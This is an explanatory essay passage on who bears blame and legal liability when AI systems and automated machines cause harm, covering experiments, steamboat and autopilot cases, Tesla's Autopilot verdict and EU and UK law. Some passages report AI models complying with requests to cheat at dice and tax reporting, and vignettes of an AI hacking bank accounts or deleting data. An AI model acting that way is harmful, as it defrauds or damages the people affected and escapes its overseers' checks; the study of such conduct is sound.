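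A fourth experiment added the developer, who had either skipped the safety tests or ignored their results. About 80 people read each version. When the AI had chosen to hack, participants rated the developer about as much a cause of the loss as the AI. They rated the user as less of a cause than people had in the story without a developer, although the new story also mentioned that the user had left the AI unsupervised. Ratings of the AI hardly changed. Participants judged the developer about equally for ignoring a warning and for never running the tests, though ignoring a known danger is usually the worse offence.

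The last experiment shows that blame can depend heavily on how the AI is described. The researchers presented it as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. The user did exactly the same thing as before, but the user's blame fell from 50 to 28. If jurors react the same way, a defence lawyer could help a client simply by naming more components of the software.

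These stories all specify who chose the crime. Often nobody knows this at first, and people then seem to blame the human. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments with 1,801 people in total. In the experiments, a team of either two humans or a human and an AI at a bank makes a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The story doesn't indicate which member was at fault.

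Participants held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible, out of 100, when the human's partner was an AI rather than another person. These effects are small to fairly large, between 0.24 and 0.71 standard deviations. In the last experiment, participants who imagined being the employee took 56 points of responsibility with an AI partner and 45 with a human one. Participants appeared to think that the AI had less freedom to decide. The researchers did not register their predictions in advance, and all four experiments were about bank loans, so they are worth repeating in other settings, such as a hospital or a building site.

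The two sets of results are consistent if people blame the AI when they are told that it made the choice and otherwise assume that the human did. In a real case, the company that runs the AI usually holds the logs that would show whether the AI or the employee made the choice. Until the company releases them, people may assume that the employee did and blame them for it.

### What happens to blame that a machine can't bear

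Jurors can think that an AI is partly at fault, but a court cannot make it pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the AI's share of the fault. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, including one in which an AI system deletes business data. Each juror divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that offers the AI, and the AI itself. Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Jurors who saw the AI they use every day as more humanlike were hardly more likely to assign fault to the AI in the cases.

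The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. Three jurors had started with the same numbers for a case about a leaked manuscript, and each changed them differently.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
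| Juror C afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share of the fault to the company. Juror B raised everyone's share in proportion. Juror C moved so much fault to the victim and the user that the company ended up with less than before, which could cost a real victim a lot of money.

How common this shift seems depends on how much one thinks the company should have taken on. If it should have taken on everything, as for Juror A, it fell short in 71 of the 97 answers that blamed the AI (73%). If scaling up in proportion is acceptable, fault moved to the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The jurors' answers can't settle which standard is right, because that is a moral and legal question.

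Even 27% may be too high, because people often give slightly different numbers when they answer the same question twice. The study ignored only small changes (up to 1.5 points in the manuscript example). The researchers could check for this variation by measuring how much answers changed among jurors who had never blamed the AI.

How often jurors blamed the AI also depended on the story. They gave it some fault in 37–40% of answers about the two cases where the company had also helped cause the harm, but in only 10–16% of answers about the other two. So they tended to blame the AI in the same cases where its company had done something wrong, rather than treating it as a substitute for the company.

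### Dilemmas and other countries

Results are less consistent when a machine must choose between two bad outcomes. According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Malle and colleagues found that people are more willing to let a robot than a human sacrifice one person to save four. Participants blamed humans much more for acting than for not acting, but blamed robots almost equally for either. Komatsu and colleagues found no such difference between humans and robots. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) describes a study by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 people judged a human, an AI or a corporation whose decision put others at risk. It interprets the study as evidence that people prefer to blame humans.

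Most of this evidence comes from Americans who fill in online surveys for a small payment. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites a rare comparison between countries, in which Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz reported in 2021 that Americans and Japanese made parallel judgments about robots in dilemmas. Both countries are rich and have long experience of industrial robots, so this finding is weak evidence about the rest of the world. It also may not apply to cases such as a failed loan application, which are very different from dilemmas.

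### Whether delegating to a machine reduces blame

People in these surveys lose nothing by blaming someone, so their answers may differ from what they would do with money at stake. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, ran an experiment with real payments for 149 people at a German university. Each person solved ten puzzles, then chose whether another participant's bonus would depend on the chooser's own answers or on those of a substitute. The substitute was a human for some choosers and, for others, an algorithm that made as many errors as the humans in the room. The participant whose bonus was at stake could then raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4.

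When things went wrong, people who had relied on themselves received an average of €0.85, while those who had delegated to the algorithm received €1.30, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.041). Among people who could delegate to a human, those who relied on themselves received €0.73 and those who delegated received €0.83, which was not a significant difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that people may escape punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a human.

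The evidence for that comparison is weak. After a failure, delegating to the algorithm was worth about 44 cents, compared with about 10 cents for delegating to a human. The researchers did not report a test of whether these amounts differ. A rough calculation from their published figures gives a p-value of about 0.2, so a difference this large would appear about one time in five by chance alone. The average adjustment was positive in every case, so even people who failed mostly received a slightly smaller reward rather than a punishment.

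Participants also don't seem to have delegated to the algorithm to avoid blame. About 56% delegated when they could use the algorithm and 46% when they could use a human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles, which is a good reason to delegate.

Feier and colleagues describe an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp in which people worked with either another human or a machine to decide how to divide money. Their feelings of guilt and responsibility did not differ significantly between the two cases. They made slightly fewer selfish choices with a machine, but this difference could also have been due to chance.

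### Cheating through a machine

People may still behave worse when they act through a machine if they can avoid stating exactly what they want. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested this with a game in which participants saw ten rolls of a die in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest report earned 35 cents on average, while claiming ten sixes earned 60.

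Some participants reported die rolls themselves, and others had a machine report them. Those who used the machine instructed it by writing a rule for each number, by choosing a set of examples for it to learn from, or by turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The first study had 597 participants. The second had 801 and made delegation optional, with nearly identical results.

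| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Machine, with a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Machine, with a choice of examples | about 50% |
| Machine, with a goal on a dial | about 15% |

To cheat using the rules, people had to write that a two should become a six, whereas with the dial they only had to ask for profit and leave the rest to the machine. The same thing could happen with tax software that lets people choose how "ambitious" their return should be.

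Part of the difference may come from how many dishonest options each method offered. The dial had seven settings, only one of which gave full priority to accuracy, so someone who turned it at random would have chosen that setting about 14% of the time. Some people may also have seen a middle setting as a compromise rather than cheating. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, so the options can't explain the whole difference.

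This would be hard to call a responsibility gap. People who chose the dishonest examples probably foresaw the result, since a separate group of participants could mostly predict what a machine would do after learning from each set. They also had an honest alternative. They kept control in both respects and only avoided having to state their intention, which doesn't make them less to blame.

However, about half of the participants in the second study chose to delegate regardless of which method was available, although the researchers had expected more to do so when a vaguer method gave them an excuse. As in the German experiment, people made little use of an excuse when deciding whether to delegate. But many people used the machine to cheat once they had one to instruct.

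Most people now instruct AI agents in ordinary language, so Köbis and colleagues also had 390 participants write instructions for both humans and AI models. About a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly as many as with written rules, and they did so equally often for humans and machines. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, participants wanted machines to declare 83% of the income and humans 85%, a small but statistically reliable difference.

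When told to cheat as much as possible, humans complied in about 25–40% of cases, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models complied in about 95% of cases in the die game and 60% in the tax game. A human assistant therefore prevents some of the dishonesty that a boss asks for. An employer who replaces the assistant with an obedient machine loses that check, even though no one has become less honest.

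The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all at least two generations old, so these rates don't describe current models. Adding a warning also reduced cheating, and a direct ban on misreporting the die, placed next to the user's instruction, helped more than a general reminder about fairness. Such a ban works in a game with one way to cheat, but a company whose agents handle thousands of tasks would have to anticipate each kind of cheating to forbid it.

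## How courts and lawmakers have assigned liability

Survey participants can assign part of the blame to a machine, but a court has to decide which people or companies must pay. When a machine takes over part of a task, lawmakers and judges have mostly kept the duty of care on the operator, moved it to the maker, or made it easier for the victim to prove a case. The United States was already using the first and third approaches for steamboats in 1838.

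### Steamboats and the burden of proof

Ten weeks after the steamboat Moselle exploded, the U.S. Congress's *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives* of passengers became law. It required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months and post the certificate where passengers could read it. Whenever a boat stopped, the person in charge had to open the safety valve, which the Moselle's captain had kept shut, or pay a $200 penalty.

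The act also made it manslaughter for anyone working on a steamboat to cause a death through misconduct, negligence or inattention, punishable by up to ten years' hard labour. In *Charge to Grand Jury* (1846), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana explained that the crew member's motive or intent made no difference.

These rules kept the duty on the people who ran the machine. Section 13 changed who had to prove negligence. A passenger scalded in a boiler explosion normally had to prove that someone had been careless, which was hard if the boiler had sunk and the engineer was dead. Under the new rule, the explosion itself counted as evidence of negligence, so the passenger didn't have to work out which member of the crew was at fault. The owner was liable unless he could show that neither he nor his employees had been negligent.

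The U.S. Supreme Court case *Steamboat New World et al. v. King* arose from an accident in June 1851, when a boiler flue exploded on a steamboat travelling from Sacramento to San Francisco. The explosion badly scalded King, a former waiter who was travelling free. The owners had evidence that inspectors had approved the boilers for at least 35 pounds of pressure and that the boat was carrying only 23. But passengers testified that it had been racing a rival to the next landing, where the first boat to arrive would pick up 25 to 50 customers. One had seen the engineer run to a window 10 or 15 times to look at the boat behind.

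No one proved that the pressure was too high, but the 1838 act did not require that proof. The court decided that the owners had failed to disprove negligence, so King kept his award of $2,500.

New Brunswick, then a British colony, adopted a similar presumption in 1839, in an act preserved by the University of New Brunswick. Under both laws, an owner could avoid liability by proving that everyone had taken proper care. Explosions continued under the American law, and in 1852 Congress passed a stricter one that tried to keep unskilled people away from the boilers.

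### The rise of product liability

For most of the nineteenth century, it was hard to sue a machine's manufacturer. In the English case *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), a mail coach broke down and injured its driver. He could not sue the man who had agreed to keep it in repair, because that man's contract was with the Postmaster General, not the driver.

American courts gradually gave up this requirement. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a wooden wheel on a car collapsed, injuring the car's owner. Buick had bought the wheel from another company but could have found the fault by inspecting it. Although Buick had sold the car through a dealer, New York's highest court held that the company owed a duty of care to the people it could expect to use its cars.

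MacPherson still had to show that Buick had been careless. California's Supreme Court removed that requirement in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), after a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and hit a man on the forehead. The court held that a manufacturer is liable if it sells a product knowing that buyers won't inspect it for defects, and a defect injures someone. Lawyers call this strict liability. The European Community adopted a similar rule in a 1985 directive.

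Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, distinguish three grounds for liability: fault, the ability to prevent the harm, and benefit from the activity. They place most product liability under prevention, since a manufacturer can build in safety measures that a user can't. They think benefit may become more important with highly autonomous machines, whose makers may be unable to foresee or prevent some harms. The benefit ground resembles Gong's proposal about responsibility, but it is more convincing because it concerns who should pay.

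Even under strict liability, the victim has to prove that the product was defective. This is fairly simple if a wheel was made of rotten wood. In most disputes about automation, however, the machine did what its maker designed it to do, so the victim has to show that the design was bad or that the maker gave too little warning.

### A pilot's duty under autopilot

On 18 July 1947 an American army fighter was flying over Wauseon, Ohio, on autopilot at 220 miles an hour when it hit a small private plane, killing its 23-year-old pilot and his 18-year-old passenger. The army pilot testified that he had looked in every direction every 15 seconds and had never seen the other plane. He didn't know about the collision until he landed.

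In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio found the pilot of a plane flying on autopilot negligent. The judge wrote that a pilot using "robot control" still had an "unavoidable" duty to keep a constant lookout, particularly on an established airway.

The court did not consider how well a person can keep watch while a machine flies, and it may not have needed to. At 220 miles an hour, the fighter covered nine-tenths of a mile in the 15 seconds between the pilot's looks, so he could easily miss a plane that was visible for less time than that. But the same rule would be harsh on someone who had to watch an empty sky for eight hours, for the reasons Bainbridge gave.

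The pilot did not have to pay, because the families had sued the United States, which the Federal Tort Claims Act makes liable for its employees' negligence. The court awarded them $19,882.50 in total, including $2,800 for the plane. The law can therefore keep a duty on operators without ruining them, as long as an employer pays the damages, but a private motorist has no employer to do this.

### Tesla and the distracted driver

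On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so he was supposed to watch the road. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside the SUV.

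In August 2025 a jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Insurance Journal (2026) reports that this was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot. Tesla owes a third of the compensation, plus punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

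| | Loss found by the jury | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's death | $59.0 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo's injuries | $70.0 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | – | $200.0 million |
| **Total** | | **$242.6 million** |

The victims' lawyers argued that the car's design was defective because Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did not use a camera to check that they were paying attention, and did not make the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

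In a motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Florida law judges a product by the technology available when it was made, and Tesla argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented this crash.

That is a strong answer to the complaint about braking, but a weaker one to the complaint about where drivers could use Autopilot, because a car doesn't need to recognise a parked SUV to switch the feature off on unsuitable roads. It is harder to say whether switching it off would have helped. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* maintains that McGee reached for his phone because he believed Autopilot would prevent a crash. If so, he might have kept his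 eyes on the road without it. Tesla argues that someone this reckless would have done the same in any car.

The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, a group of business associations supported Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), arguing that such verdicts will make manufacturers abandon new safety technology. This argument has some merit. If a feature prevents ten crashes and contributes to one, the maker may have to pay for that crash without being compensated for preventing the others. But buyers will often pay more for a safer car, and a maker can also reduce its liability by limiting where people use the feature.

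The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the verdict, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes. The cut would reduce Tesla's total to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

Brouse and Benavides both involved someone who failed to keep watch while a machine steered. In Benavides, the Miami jury also considered whether Tesla should have expected that failure and designed for it. The jury still put two-thirds of the responsibility on the driver. Under the traditional rule, he would have borne all of it, because Autopilot seems to have worked as Tesla specified.

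### Traffic offences without a driver

Traffic law assumes that each car has a driver whom the police can fine or prosecute. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* changes this for automated cars in Britain. It creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person in the car who is able to take control but is not controlling it while an authorised self-driving feature is on. Under section 47, this person does not commit an offence arising from the way the car is driven, subject to exceptions in section 48.

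*Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, by the law firm SHMA, explains that responsibility passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", which may be the manufacturer. If the car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator also has duties. A regulator can fine the authorised entity, order it to fix the problem or withdraw its authorisation, rather than giving it a speeding ticket in the driver's place. These powers suit software better than a ticket does, because a fault in one car is probably present in thousands of others.

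Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is only partly in force. Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* reports that the rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026. Restrictions on how companies may market automated cars follow on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. The Act's protection of users from prosecution for how a car drives itself applies only to authorised vehicles, and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* expects the authorisation system in the second half of 2027. Until then, a British driver who lets a car drive itself can still be prosecuted for how it drives.

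California has made a smaller change. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because the car had no driver. Since July 2026, a law called AB 1777 has let police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The law sets no fine for the violation. The notices mainly give the department a record of the cars' violations, which it can use when deciding whether to restrict a company's permit.

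### Software and AI

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that nobody is liable because an AI caused the harm autonomously. The law, AB 316, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm.

AB 316 addresses only part of Matthias's argument. The maker of his learning lift could no longer escape liability by pointing out that the lift had changed its own settings. The maker could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the half-hour wait, because the law lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability and blame other people. The law also creates no new duty, so the victim still needs an ordinary legal claim, such as negligence or a defective product.

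The EU has gone further with a new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI models, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. Matthias argues that unpredictability excuses the maker, but under the directive the maker takes on that risk by selling the product.

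The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the technology is so complex that the victim would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the harm, a court can presume either one if the victim shows that it is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, much as a steamboat owner could in 1838.

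The directive's disclosure rule addresses a problem from the Tesla case. Electrek reports that an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims' lawyers did not exist, and that the judge later sanctioned the company. Not every victim can find such a researcher, but under the directive a company that withholds its logs risks losing the case for doing so.

However, the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for their work. It would not help Matthias's executive, who lost money by missing a meeting, or a business whose database an AI agent deleted. They would have to rely on contracts or national law, and a software licence may limit what they can recover.

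The EU's AI Act tries to prevent harm by keeping people in control. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products such as lifts.

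Article 14 requires the maker to give the overseer a realistic chance of catching faults, a duty that *Brouse* did not impose. It is hard to show that the chance is realistic. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command that they could have refused, so a useful test under the article would have to measure how often actual overseers catch real faults, as well as check whether they have a stop button.

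The United States has no comparable federal law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law. The liability rule would matter most in a case like Carro and Lagnado's, where the AI chose to hack bank accounts, because it would give the bank's customers a claim against the developer.

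### Autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 the parties endorsed the principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Like *Brouse*, the principle keeps the duty on the operator, but it doesn't specify which operator, or what a commander must know about a weapon before using it.

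An expert group has been drafting elements of a possible agreement and is due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The drafts would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and would require human judgement and control over the rest. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block the result. In late 2025, more than 150 countries voted in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee to move the work forward, but the United States and Russia voted against. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force.

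For now, the ordinary laws of war apply. They hold states responsible for what their armed forces do, and let courts convict individuals of war crimes. A conviction usually requires intent or knowledge, so the careful officer in Sparrow's example would be difficult to convict. The state could still owe compensation, but the victims' families generally can't sue it themselves, as the families in Ohio could.

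### One robotaxi injury under three rules

Suppose a robotaxi steers around a stopped bus and hits a cyclist, whose injuries cost her $300,000. One company made the car, and a taxi company runs it. A remote assistant at the taxi company had approved the path around the bus. The cyclist came into view two seconds before the impact, and the assistant would have needed five seconds to respond.

If the law keeps the duty on the operator, the cyclist sues the taxi company and has to show that the assistant was careless. A judge who follows *Brouse* closely might hold that the duty to keep watch was unavoidable and award her the full $300,000. That judgment would blame the assistant for a crash that nobody in that job could have stopped. A judge who asks what a reasonable assistant could have done in two seconds might clear the assistant and leave the cyclist with nothing. She might do better by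 arguing that the taxi company was careless to rely on remote staff to keep watch.

If the duty moves to the maker, the assistant's reaction time matters much less. The cyclist has to prove that the car was defective, which means paying experts to examine its software. Suppose this costs $150,000 and gives her a 50% chance of winning. On average she would gain

0.5 × $300,000 − $150,000 = $0

so she has no financial reason to sue, even though the law is on her side about half the time.

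Now suppose the court presumes a defect unless the maker disproves it, and requires the maker to hand over the car's logs. If the plaintiff's costs fall to $40,000 and her chance of winning rises to 80%, she gains $200,000 on average. But the maker will sometimes pay for a crash that even a perfect car would have had, because it can't prove that its car was sound.

| Technique | What the cyclist must show | Who pays | Main weakness |
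|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the duty on the operator | The assistant or taxi company was careless | Taxi company | Blames people who had little control, or leaves her unpaid |
| Move the duty to the maker | The car was defective | Maker | Proof may cost more than it is worth |
| Ease the burden of proof | The crash, and sometimes that a defect is likely | Whoever can't disprove the claim | Some defendants pay for harm they didn't cause |

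Moving the duty to the maker also does the most to prevent future crashes, because the maker can change the software in every car, while the taxi company can only retrain its assistants or buy different cars. But the maker's duty has little practical effect unless the law also eases the burden of proof, which is presumably why the EU did both.

Splitting the fault can undo some of this. If a jury found the taxi company two-thirds responsible and the maker one-third, and each had to pay only its own share, as in the Tesla case, the cyclist would get $100,000 from the maker. If the taxi company were bankrupt and uninsured, she would get nothing more.

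Custers and colleagues suggest presuming that everyone involved is liable unless they can prove that they owed no duty of care. The cyclist could then sue both companies without first finding out which was at fault. But a small firm that supplied the car's maps might also have to go to court to prove that it wasn't liable, and Custers and colleagues accept that their approach could discourage innovation. To reduce these problems, they would make anyone who was only partly responsible only partly liable. A 2018 British act is simpler for the victim. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

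### Whether compensation closes the gap

If the British insurer pays the cyclist her $300,000 within a month, and both companies and the assistant took every reasonable care, one answer is that no gap remains. The payment has compensated her as fully as money can, and nobody can fairly be blamed. Strict liability has separated payment from blame since 1963, and few people see a moral problem left over when a manufacturer that was not careless pays for harm caused by a faulty power tool.

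The other answer is that she was owed more than money. Custers and colleagues define a liability gap as a mismatch between legal liability and moral responsibility, so a gap can remain if the wrong party pays. A payment can also hide who was responsible. AECL settled one lawsuit before the Therac-25's programmer could testify, and a quick payment from an insurer might similarly mean that nobody examines the robotaxi's logs.

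Each answer is right about a different kind of responsibility. Paying victims can settle liability, but it doesn't explain what happened. In the bail experiments by Lima and colleagues, people wanted a justification more than blame or compensation. Lawmakers could meet that demand by requiring companies to give victims the crash records even when a case settles.

Blame is harder to settle with money. The $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla was an attempt to express blame, but Tesla argues that Florida law allows such damages only for a disregard for life as serious as manslaughter. If the companies behind the robotaxi were careful, no court could honestly find that they showed such disregard. The law would then be right not to condemn anyone for the cyclist's injuries, though she may still feel that someone should be.
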